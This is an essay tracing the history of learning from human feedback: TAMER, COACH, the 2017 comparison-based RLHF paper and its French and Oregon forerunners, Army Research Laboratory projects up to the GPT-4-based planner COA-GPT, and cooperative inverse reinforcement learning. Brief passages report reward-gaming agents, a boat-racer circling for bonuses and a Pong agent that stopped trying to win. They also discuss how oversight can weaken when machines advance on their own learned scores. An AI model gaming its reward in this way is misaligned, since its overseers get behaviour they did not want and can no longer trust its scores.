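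Little else in the paper resembles the programme. The agents did not work through lessons that built on one another or use the shared formal language, and they were tested on a computer game and a standard textbook problem. A graduate fellowship leaves the student largely free to choose a subject, so Knox might well have done this research without DARPA.

Stone had also worked on a related idea before the programme began. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) described Cobot, a program that took part in LambdaMOO, an online chat community, and learned from its users' rewards and punishments. Stone was one of the five researchers, all then at AT&T Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory. *Cobot*, a later paper by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reported that 254 users had rewarded or punished the program 3,171 times over five months.

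Cobot used these signals as ordinary rewards, so the separate model of the trainer was new in TAMER. Stone brought the broader question of how an agent could learn from people's approval with him from a telephone company. DARPA probably helped Knox and Stone pursue this question and may have encouraged them to concentrate on non-programmers, but the evidence that the agency suggested the question to them is weak.

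### Why TAMER can forget

TAMER's main assumption is that feedback depends on the state and the action. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green squares. They told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

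The trainers gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats. At the first step of the third round, the median response to the same action in the same state was 24 if the dog had previously been bad, −23.5 if it had been alright and −18 if it had been good. People were rewarding improvement and punishing dogs that got worse or stayed mediocre.

Knox and Stone had expected trainers to raise their standards as an agent improved, and they chose a learning method that could follow the change. But when trainers praise a good action less because the agent now does it reliably, TAMER lowers its estimate of that action, which can make the agent perform worse.

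MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure with a small wheeled robot. They trained it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large number, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for staying, and it then moved forward. Suppose the robot's estimate of the reward was 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A single reward of 1 pulls the estimate for staying down towards 1, and the robot moves once that estimate falls below 3.

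MacGlashan and colleagues proposed an alternative called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It treats feedback as a measure of advantage, meaning how much better an action is than what the agent usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the long-term value of taking the action and then carrying on as usual, and V is the long-term value of the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle one has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1 for an agent that usually takes the worst, and 2 − 3 = −1 for an agent that usually takes the best. This matches how people treated the dogs. For an agent that already takes the best action, that action has an advantage of 3 − 3 = 0, which fits the common observation that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on.

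COACH makes an action more likely after any positive feedback and less likely after any negative feedback, rather than storing a target for each action, so even weak praise cannot make an action less likely. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons, such as going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.

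The dog experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on what the agent was doing before. The robot comparison is weaker, because the only trainer was a member of the research team who used the teaching strategies that COACH was designed for. It shows that TAMER can forget, but not how often ordinary trainers would run into the problem. A later survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), pointed out that each of these algorithms works well only if trainers give the kind of feedback it assumes, and that the instructions trainers receive can change the feedback they give.

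### From approving actions to comparing clips

Asking a trainer which of two pieces of behaviour is better avoids part of this difficulty, because the trainer doesn't have to decide how much praise the agent deserves at that point in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind built the modern form of RLHF on such comparisons. They presented the research as a response to concerns that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from human values.

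Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell. A neural network adjusts its predicted rewards to fit all the answers so far, and the agent continues training on the new predictions.

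A clip's score is the sum of its predicted rewards. If two clips score 3 and 2, the odds that a person prefers the first are e¹ to 1, a probability of about 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which lowers the probability to about 71%. They trained several reward networks and mostly asked people about pairs on which the networks disagreed, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

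In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The results for seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained in the same way on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons of their own to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, without anyone having written a reward function for a backflip.

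Human judgements had become cheap enough to train a large neural network. People saw less than 1% of what the agents did. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

The learned reward could still miss part of what mattered if all the comparisons were made at the start of training. Christiano and colleagues tested this with a program that knew the true reward and made the comparisons in place of people. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

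OpenAI later applied the same approach to language models, with people comparing pieces of text instead of clips, and it became a standard step in making chatbots. Human feedback is now one training signal among several. For example, in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its R1 model with automatic checks for mathematics and code, and with reward models meant to capture human preferences for more general requests. Developers also have AI systems make many of the comparisons that people used to make.

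### Where the method came from

TAMER and RLHF both learn a model of a person's judgement, so that an agent can go on training or acting when the person isn't there. They differ in most other respects. A TAMER trainer rates actions live, and the agent maximises only the immediate predicted rating. In RLHF, people usually compare recorded behaviour, and the agent in the 2017 experiments maximised predicted reward over time.

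Christiano and colleagues listed TAMER among experiments with real human feedback whose "algorithmic approach is less similar" to theirs, and did not say that they had built on it. They added that it had dealt with much simpler settings. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, they mentioned that TAMER also learns a reward function, but from ratings given by a trainer who watches the agent as it behaves.

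They did say that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as the research of Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag in France. The French team worked on swarms of robots, where an expert may be unable to write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can recognise good behaviour by the group. Their *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) describes an earlier system in which the robot shows the expert a new behaviour, the expert ranks it against previous ones, and the robot uses the rankings to model the expert's preferences and decide what to try next. In a simulated maze, the robot reached its goal after showing an average of 39 behaviours, compared with 140 without the learned model.

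*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of questions by choosing behaviours whose ranking would be most useful. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment, though a program supplied them in place of the expert. The European Union project Symbrion and the French national research agency funded both papers, neither of which cited TAMER.

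The short clips came from a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, in which an expert compared two brief runs that began from the same state. They thought people would find this easier than judging the long demonstrations in the French research, though the expert in their experiments was a program, as it was in the French ones. In Mountain Car, the agent needed more than 500 random comparisons to learn as much as it did from 50 well-chosen ones. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their way of collecting feedback "closely follows" this paper. Wilson and colleagues were at Oregon State University and named one sponsor, the Office of Naval Research.

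| Research | How the teacher judged | Who supported it | How Christiano and colleagues described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot | Rewards and punishments in a chat room | AT&T Labs employed the original team | Did not cite it |
| TAMER | Live approval or disapproval | National Science Foundation and DARPA | "Less similar" |
| Akrour and colleagues | Rankings of whole behaviours | European Union and French research agency | "Same basic approach" |
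| Wilson and colleagues | Comparisons of short runs | Office of Naval Research | "Closely follows" |

In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that turns scores into probabilities, as a way to analyse paired comparisons. Chess ratings use a similar calculation.

### How much RLHF owes to military money

The case for an important debt to DARPA rests on TAMER, which appeared in 2009, before the French and Oregon papers. It showed that people with no technical background could train an agent through a learned model of their approval. Christiano and colleagues cited Knox's dissertation and may have taken more from this work than their description suggests.

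The evidence that RLHF did not descend from TAMER is stronger. The French team developed a similar loop two years after TAMER, with civilian money and without citing it, and Christiano and colleagues said they followed the French loop. Stone had good reason to point out any link between TAMER and RLHF, yet the survey he wrote with Zhang and colleagues puts the two in separate sections and names the French and Oregon papers among the forerunners of learning from comparisons. The 2017 method would probably have looked much the same without TAMER.

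The Navy's contribution, the use of short clips, is easier to find in the final method. Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed considerably more comparisons to get the same results from single frames. Still, Wilson and colleagues presented their short runs as an improvement on the French approach, so the Navy's money added to an idea that Europe had paid for. The French team had already suggested in 2011 that an expert might like or dislike only a fragment of a behaviour, and someone would probably have tried shorter comparisons soon anyway.

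Most of the remaining work was to make the method function with large neural networks and real people, and Christiano and colleagues thanked only OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting that work. Defence funding contributed a useful component to RLHF, but RLHF does not depend on it. Civilian sponsors are also interested in machines that non-specialists can teach. In February 2024, the French research agency began a four-year grant of €292,376 for a project in which Akrour plans to have agents learn farm management solely from human feedback, without help from an expert in reinforcement learning.

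DARPA had described in detail the teachable machine it wanted, but the research funded by the Navy grant had a clearer influence on RLHF. There is no sign that the Navy asked for the method Wilson and colleagues developed. They tested it on standard problems unrelated to ships, such as balancing a pole and riding a bicycle. Military research on TAMER continued for longer, because Army researchers later rebuilt it with a deep neural network.

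## The Army Research Laboratory: from Atari bowling to battle planning

Three Army Research Laboratory (ARL) scientists, Garrett Warnell, Nicholas Waytowich and Vernon Lawhern, rebuilt TAMER with Peter Stone, one of its inventors. Waytowich later co-wrote papers about landing drones, playing Minecraft and drafting battle plans. Across these papers, the group's research moved from a bowling game in 2017 to the work of a military headquarters in 2024.

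The original TAMER predicted a trainer's approval with a weighted sum, which was enough when a few numbers described the agent's situation. But a robot with a camera receives tens of thousands of numbers at every step. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) wanted to let people train such a robot in minutes.

### Learning approval from images

A Deep TAMER agent still takes whichever action it predicts the trainer will like most, but it uses a deep neural network to make the prediction. Warnell and colleagues tested it on Bowling, an old Atari video game. Each state consisted of the two latest screens, or 51,200 brightness values. Learning from so much raw data would take far longer than a trainer would tolerate, so they compressed the images first.

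The researchers used an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained before any person took part. The first network reduced two screens to 100 numbers, and the second reconstructed the screens from those numbers. An accurate reconstruction meant that the 100 numbers had kept most of the picture. The researchers then froze the first network and stopped using the second. During a session, the agent only had to train a small network that turned the 100 numbers into a predicted approval for each of the game's four actions.

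Their second change concerned what counts as an error. The original program added up its weighted predictions for recent steps and compared the total with the trainer's feedback. Suppose two steps have a weight of 0.5 each, the program predicts an approval of 2 for one and 0 for the other, and the trainer gives 1. The total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, which matches the feedback, so the program learns nothing. Deep TAMER calculates a separate error for each step:

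w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Here h is the feedback, Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted approval and w is the step's weight. In the example, both predictions are wrong by 1, and the program moves both towards the trainer's feedback of 1. Warnell and colleagues expected this change to reflect trainers' intentions better, but they did not test it on its own.

The third change was to reuse old feedback. TAMER learned from each step once, while Deep TAMER stored every signal, about 1,000 in a 15-minute session, and learned from them repeatedly. It ran an update each time the trainer pressed a key, about once every 25 steps, and another from stored feedback every ten steps. This made about 14 updates per 100 steps, only four of which needed a new key press.

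### Nine trainers and a bowling game

In Bowling, the player lines up a character, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. Several advanced reinforcement learning programs had scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training, probably because the game gives points rarely.

Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. After seven minutes of training, the agents' average score had passed the trainers' average. By the end it had also passed the published score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did, and the other three produced one that was about as good. Nine trainers who used the original TAMER on the same images taught their agents nothing useful.

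The trainers had played only two games, so they were easy to beat, and the tester's score is a better yardstick. Bowling also suits the method because a throw is over in seconds and anyone can see how many pins fell. Most trainers waited for the pins to fall before reacting, so Warnell and colleagues assumed a delay of between 0.2 and 4 seconds. When they tried a different assumption with eight trainers, the agents did worse, so the method depends on correctly guessing how long people take to respond. The researchers did not try it on any other game.

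### The needs of an army in the field

Warnell and colleagues compared Deep TAMER with the preference-comparison method that OpenAI and DeepMind had published earlier that year. The preference method needs a simulator running in the background while people answer questions, and a robot outdoors may not have one. It also needed about 10 million steps of simulated practice during the interaction, which required very powerful computers. They wrote that Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps and an ordinary laptop.

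At about 20 steps a second, seven minutes of bowling is roughly 8,400 steps, which is more than "a few thousand" but still around a thousandth of what the comparison method used. The claim about simulators needs a larger qualification, because although no simulator ran in the background during training, the autoencoder had already learned from screens that the researchers collected in simulation.

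These advantages closely match what ARL later said it wanted. *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, a set of slides from October 2023 (Lane and Rexwinkle, 2023), describes "soldier-guided adaptation", a line of research in which soldiers would retrain machines in the field. The methods had to use less data, reduce the work of labelling it, retrain much faster and not require experts. The slides came six years after Deep TAMER, so they cannot show that the Army asked for it. ARL's scientists may have helped to write the requirements by showing what was possible.

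Three of the paper's four authors worked for ARL, which is better evidence of the Army's role than the acknowledgements. Those mention no Army grant, but name the National Science Foundation, Intel, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin as supporters of Stone's group in Texas. Measuring military influence by counting Army grants in acknowledgements would therefore miss this paper.

### Demonstrating, taking over and judging

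Approval alone teaches a complicated skill slowly, because the agent has to behave well by chance before anyone can approve of it. In *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018) proposed starting with more direct help. Vinicius Goecks was then at Texas A&M University and later joined ARL.

Their cycle has four stages. First, a person demonstrates the task while the machine learns to imitate. The machine then tries the task while the person watches and takes the controls when something is about to go wrong. In the third stage, the person only approves or disapproves. Finally, the machine practises alone with reinforcement learning, using a reward function it inferred from the earlier stages. The Arizona teachers in the Bootstrapped Learning programme had taught in a similar order, giving most of their feedback late, though Waytowich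 and colleagues did not cite that study.

They suggested several rules for moving between stages. The machine might advance when it reaches a set level of performance, when the person has no more demonstrations to give, or when its own actions score higher than the person's under the reward function it has learned. The last rule is risky for oversight because if the reward function doesn't match what the person wants, the scores will be wrong too, and the machine may gain independence too early.

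The paper contained no experiments. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues used Army funding to build and test the first two stages in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018). Four people taught a simulated drone to land within half a metre of the centre of a small platform on top of a vehicle. In one condition they flew every training flight themselves. In another they flew the first half, then let the drone fly and held down a joystick trigger whenever they wanted to take over.

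After 20 training flights, the drones that had learned from both demonstrations and interventions landed successfully in 90.25% of tests, compared with 76.25% for those that had learned from demonstrations alone. After eight flights, the rates were 74.75% and 54%. The combined method also used less data (38% less after 20 flights), because a person who takes over records only part of a flight. Interventions alone gave the worst results, since the drone began by moving at random.

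The improvement has a fairly simple explanation. A competent pilot demonstrates good flights, so the demonstrations contain no examples of recovering from a bad one. When the drone flies itself, small errors carry it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Each takeover happens in one of these situations and provides an example of how to recover. This reasoning is more persuasive than the size of the effect, which four participants are too few to establish.

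Taking over is also a form of oversight, which here both prevents a crash and gives the agent an example to learn from. Goecks and colleagues observed that this shifts responsibility for fail-safes from developers to users, and they listed the need for constant supervision as a limitation. They hoped that later versions would detect when their uncertainty was high and ask for help.

This form of training began outside the Army. The papers credit *Trial without Error*, a 2017 study by William Saunders and other civilian alignment researchers, with using it to train reinforcement learning agents without a catastrophe. A person watched the agent and blocked its disastrous actions. ARL's researchers combined that idea with demonstrations and applied it to a drone. They continued the work in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2019), which the same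 Army agreement funded.

### An Army team in an alignment contest

In 2021, ARL researchers entered a contest that alignment researchers had designed. Rohin Shah, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and his fellow organisers wanted methods that don't depend on someone writing down the right score in advance. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat-racing agent that received points for collecting bonus items. It learned to circle forever picking them up and never finished the race.

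The organisers chose Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a world of blocks. Their proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), says they deliberately designed the tasks without reward functions. Agents had to find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall and take a picture of it, pen up two animals in a village, and build a house that suited the village without damaging it. Because no simple program can tell whether a waterfall is beautiful, the organisers paid people to watch pairs of videos and say which agent had done better. They then turned the answers into scores, using a method similar to chess ratings.

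About 300 people registered, and ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. The winning team, KAIROS, consisted of Goecks and Waytowich of ARL, David Watkins-Valls of Columbia University and Bharat Prakash of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. It also won the prize for the most human-like agent. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that ARL sponsored the team's research.

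The agent combined learning with ordinary programming. The team labelled 81,888 images and trained a network with a design modelled on Deep TAMER's to recognise scenes such as "inside a cave" or "animals in view". A second network learned to move around by imitating recorded human players. The researchers wrote most of the rest by hand, including the steps for building the waterfall and a rule for getting out of deep water. When the first network detected a cave, for instance, a script made the agent throw a snowball to signal that it had finished.

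In the contest's scores, zero is roughly the average entry.

| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | Organisers' imitation program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Making a waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Penning animals | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| Building a house | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

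KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Its average score on the other three tasks was slightly below zero, compared with 0.74 for Obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. Shah and colleagues thought a second round of judging might well have changed the order of the top three.

The team's own comparisons also suggest that learning to move like a person contributed little. Seven judges made 268 comparisons between versions of the agent. The full agent got a skill rating of 25.5, and a version that moved at random but was otherwise the same got 24.2, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either rating. A program that only imitated people got 20.3, and human players got 32.6. Both of the better versions used the scene-recognising network and the hand-written rules, so the experiment cannot separate the contributions of the two.

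None of the top teams had people give feedback while the agent was learning. NotYourRL tried a version of the 2017 preference method, but ran out of time and had a program make the comparisons by fixed rules, such as always preferring human play to the agent's. The reward model predicted more than 80% of those choices correctly but produced no visible improvement, so the team left it out. The Army team had only four days of computing for all the tasks, so programming in what its members already knew was a sensible choice, and the rules allowed it.

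The contest brought the two communities into direct contact, and Goecks and Waytowich wrote the retrospective with the organisers, among others. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a great deal of AI safety research, supported the contest, as did Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and AI Journal. The Army funded one of the solutions to a problem that civilians had chosen. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the organisers' second contest, which concentrated on using human feedback to adjust large pre-trained models.

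### Fifty trainers at Duke

ARL also pays universities to develop live feedback further. Its STRONG programme partly funded *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers at Duke University worked with Waytowich to replace the key presses with a scale. Trainers moved a mouse pointer up or down the scale to give the agent a graded rating at every step. While the agent learned, a second network learned to imitate the trainer's ratings. After ten minutes the person could leave, and the second network rated the agent instead.

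Unlike TAMER, GUIDE treats ratings as ordinary rewards and adds them to the game's own. Its agent also takes future rewards into account, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 instead of 0, so in principle it could delay finishing a game to collect more positive ratings. In the two maze games, however, each step lost the agent 1 point and the highest rating was also 1, so it gained nothing by delaying.

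Fifty people with no knowledge of the method trained agents to bowl, to find treasure in a maze and to catch an opponent at hide-and-seek. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of an agent that learned only from the game's reward. It was up to 50% higher than that of an updated Deep TAMER, but that comparison is less fair because Deep TAMER learned only from the person, while GUIDE also received the game's reward.

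Before the training, everyone took tests of skills such as reacting quickly and mentally rotating shapes. Those who did best tended to train better agents. The strength of this relationship is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues reported a correlation of 7.522, and no correlation can exceed 1.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, two of the Duke researchers (Ji and Chen, 2025) later re-examined the data from the 50 trainers and found that people often rated nearly identical behaviour quite differently at different times. They might at first reward a treasure hunter for exploring, but later mark it down for not heading straight to the treasure. The earlier experiment with virtual dogs had shown the same tendency.

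The researchers assumed that a person's standards stay about the same for five seconds. Each five-second window contained ten rated clips, which make 45 pairs. For each pair, the program recorded the higher-rated clip as preferred, or a tie if the ratings differed by less than 5% of the scale. It then trained a reward model on these comparisons in the standard way. In a second version, the models from all 50 trainers voted on each pair.

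The comparisons worked better than the raw ratings in all three games with the 15 trainers who had scored highest on the tests. With all 50, they did slightly worse in the treasure hunt, where careless trainers probably did more harm. Voting gave the best results in every game, and in both mazes it beat a reward function that experts had written. Deep TAMER had offered live ratings as an alternative to preference comparisons, but eight years later researchers in the same line of work got better results from live ratings by turning them into comparisons.

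### From one robot to a headquarters

By 2024 the ARL group was applying these ideas to command and control, the military term for how commanders make decisions, issue orders and follow what happens. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) set out a research agenda in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, presented at a NATO symposium in Germany. They argued that commanders will have to decide faster, with scattered forces and unreliable communications, and that planning by a fixed sequence of steps is too slow. They wanted planning software that staff could correct by instruction, demonstration or feedback.

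The agenda contains no experiments, but it is a useful list of what a sponsor thinks existing methods cannot do. Most of these methods learn from one person or treat a group as one person. A headquarters has many people with different jobs and knowledge, and some leave mid-operation. Madison and colleagues asked how software should handle conflicting feedback and avoid losing a vital warning that only one or two people give. They suggested weighting feedback by expertise or quality. An army normally settles disagreements by rank, so such a system could give more weight to a sergeant's correction than to a colonel's, and the agenda does not address whether it should.

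They also wanted the software to handle several levels of command at once and to work in whatever time is available, from minutes to days. The agenda also included finding out which people work best with such systems, a question the Duke tests had begun to address. They expected small applications within five years and more advanced ones by 2040.

Much of the research they proposed to build on was civilian. They cited the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from comparisons. They also pointed to the training of ChatGPT, in which people ranked the model's answers, as a promising example of people and AI working together through language.

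### A language model drafts the plan

At the same symposium, the group presented a system of this kind, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), which used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo to draft courses of action, the Army's term for candidate plans that give each unit a task. The model received a description of the mission, the terrain and the forces on both sides, with some excerpts from military doctrine, and produced plans within seconds. The commander could choose one, type comments, read the revised version and approve it. The software then ran the approved plan in a simulation and reported the results.

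A commander's comments are added to the model's input text, so they change the current plan but do not train the model or carry over to the next plan. GPT-4 Turbo could follow such comments partly because OpenAI had trained its models on human judgements. The Army had spent years developing its own ways for machines to learn from people, but in this project it relied on a commercial product trained with this rival method.

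Goecks and Waytowich tested the system on one fictional battle in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Even without comments, the plans drafted from text alone scored higher on average than the laboratory's earlier reinforcement learning programs, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Comments raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert.

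To keep the comparison consistent, the researchers used the same two comments every time instead of having commanders react to the plans. The second comment specified where particular units should go, so some of the improvement came from the tactics of whoever wrote it. The enemy was also simple, with units that held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol.

The plans lost more friendly units than the earlier programs, and the human expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggested that the plans lost more because each unit received one order at the start, while the expert and the other programs could give new orders throughout. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

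They also concluded that the plans matched the commander's intent, but their main measure was the game score, which gave points for advancing and for destroying enemy units and subtracted points for losses and retreats. The score did not measure whether a commander would have wanted the plan. Better evidence comes from an example in which the plan changed as each comment required. It shows that the model could follow a clear instruction, but a commander's intent also includes things that nobody thinks to write down, such as keeping the fighting away from a hospital.

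### Keeping a person in the process

The obvious worry about this work is that methods for making machines follow people's wishes also make armies faster at fighting. The ARL researchers mainly answer that a person stays in charge. In COA-GPT, the commander picks, corrects and approves the plan, which puts the system near level 2 or 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. Madison and colleagues wanted people to resolve ethical dilemmas and check incoming information for deception, and wanted teams organised so that people could "make informed, timely decisions over AI systems".

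This answer has some force, because a machine that soldiers can correct is safer than one that only its manufacturer can change, particularly when it meets something its designers did not foresee. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) describes a set of tools that would help soldiers work out when and why a robot has deviated from what they expected. Soldiers could then correct the robot with human-guided machine learning. The announcement gives no results to show how well the tools work.

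But the value of approval depends on the time and attention given to it. COA-GPT is meant to reduce planning to minutes, and the experiment did not test whether a commander would notice a bad plan in that time. People will also have more machines to watch. Lane and Rexwinkle put the ratio of crew to systems at four to one for the Abrams tank and at less than one to one for the next generation of combat vehicles, where drones and software agents also count as systems. They wanted to reduce the soldiers' "control and oversight burden". A person could formally remain in the process while supervising each machine much less than before.

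The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would probably not apply to COA-GPT, because it is a planning aid, even though its plans can include orders for a unit to attack a particular target.

It would also be hard to support only the peaceful uses. In 2023, a year before COA-GPT, Goecks and Waytowich published DisasterResponseGPT, which drafts emergency plans in much the same way but uses disaster relief guidelines instead of military doctrine. A researcher who makes that system better at following a relief coordinator's comments also makes it better at following a commander's.

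## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: an alignment theory with a DARPA grant

The Army's researchers wanted machines that soldiers could correct. In 2016, four computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, studied a more abstract version of that relationship. They asked how a person and a robot should behave if the robot's only aim is to help the person, but it does not yet know what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) presents their answer as a formal definition of the alignment problem. The other two researchers were Pieter Abbeel, who works on robot learning, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook. The four thanked DARPA for its support at a time when Russell was campaigning against autonomous weapons.

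### A reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for alignment. The first is that a robot that infers a reward function by watching someone's morning routine could learn the goal of getting coffee for itself instead of making it for the person. Making the person's reward the robot's permanent objective easily fixes this.

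The method also wrongly assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they won't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The robot would learn more if the person stopped to explain and it asked questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

The researchers therefore defined a game for two players, a person and a robot. The reward depends on the situation, on what both players do and on θ, a number or list of numbers that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value of θ. At every step, both players see the situation, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward, calculated with the real θ. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the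 person to teach, because each will do so whenever it raises their shared reward.

Planning for two players is usually much harder than planning for one, since each may have seen things the other has not. In this game the only private knowledge is θ, which never changes, so one can replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. The coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make staples if you like staples better". The person's action is then evidence about θ. The coordinator needs to track only the current situation and the current probabilities for θ. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard single-agent planning problem, and researchers already had algorithms for small ones.

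The coordinator is a mathematical device. It assumes that the person and the robot have agreed on a complete plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality".

### Paperclips and staples

The paper's main example is a game in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, a number from 0 to 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends.

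Suppose the robot starts with every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and knows that the person will make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. The person makes two staples. The robot now knows that θ is between 0 and 1/3, so its average estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that will learn nothing more about θ should act as if θ equalled this average.

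| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 90 × 5/6 | 75 |
| 50 of each | 50 × 1/6 + 50 × 5/6 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 90 × 1/6 | 15 |

The robot makes 90 staples. If the person had made one of each, the average would have stayed at 1/2. Ninety of either item would then have been worth 45, and the robot would have made 50 of each.

More surprisingly, the person can do better by not making the items they value most. Someone with a θ of 0.49 likes staples very slightly better. Working alone, this person would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects people to act this way would respond with 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. But if the robot treats one of each as a request for an even split, the person can make one of each, giving up 0.02, and get a response worth 50.

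The signal is worthwhile when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ) in total, while one of each followed by 50 of each is always worth 51. The two totals are equal when θ is 41/92, and the same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92. Between these limits, a person does best by making one of each, although someone working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. The best choice for teaching a task can therefore differ from the best choice for doing it alone.

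One of the paper's four reviewers for the NIPS conference asked whether this result depended on the two players having different abilities (NIPS, 2016). In this example it does. The robot makes 100 items if it splits its effort and 90 if it specialises, while the person makes two either way. If the robot also made the same total either way, an even split would never beat the better of the two extremes, so the person would have no reason to ask for an even split.

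### A demonstration designed to teach

The researchers then tested the idea on a simulated robot that moves around a grid. Some areas are worth visiting and others worth avoiding. The teacher and the robot both know where these areas, or "features", are centred, but only the teacher knows how good or bad each one is. For the first half of the game, the teacher steers while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random position and moves by itself.

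An expert demonstration goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where the best area is but little else. A demonstration meant to teach also visits the second-best area. To produce one, the researchers' program looked for the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward the path earns. The second is a penalty that grows with the mismatch between φ(τ), how much of each feature the path covers, and φ(θ), how much the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be clearer.

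The researchers drew 500 sets of preferences at random and gave both kinds of demonstration for each. They measured regret, which is the reward the robot would have collected if it had known θ, minus the reward it actually collected.

| Number of features | Regret after expert demonstration | Regret after instructive demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |

The teacher and the robot had the same moves here, so instructive teaching can help even when their abilities don't differ. The size of the improvement is less informative, because the teacher was a program that could predict how the robot would interpret each path, and few human teachers could do that. Another NIPS reviewer reasonably wondered whether the expert did badly because it gave only one demonstration. Several expert paths from different starting points would have shown the robot more of the grid.

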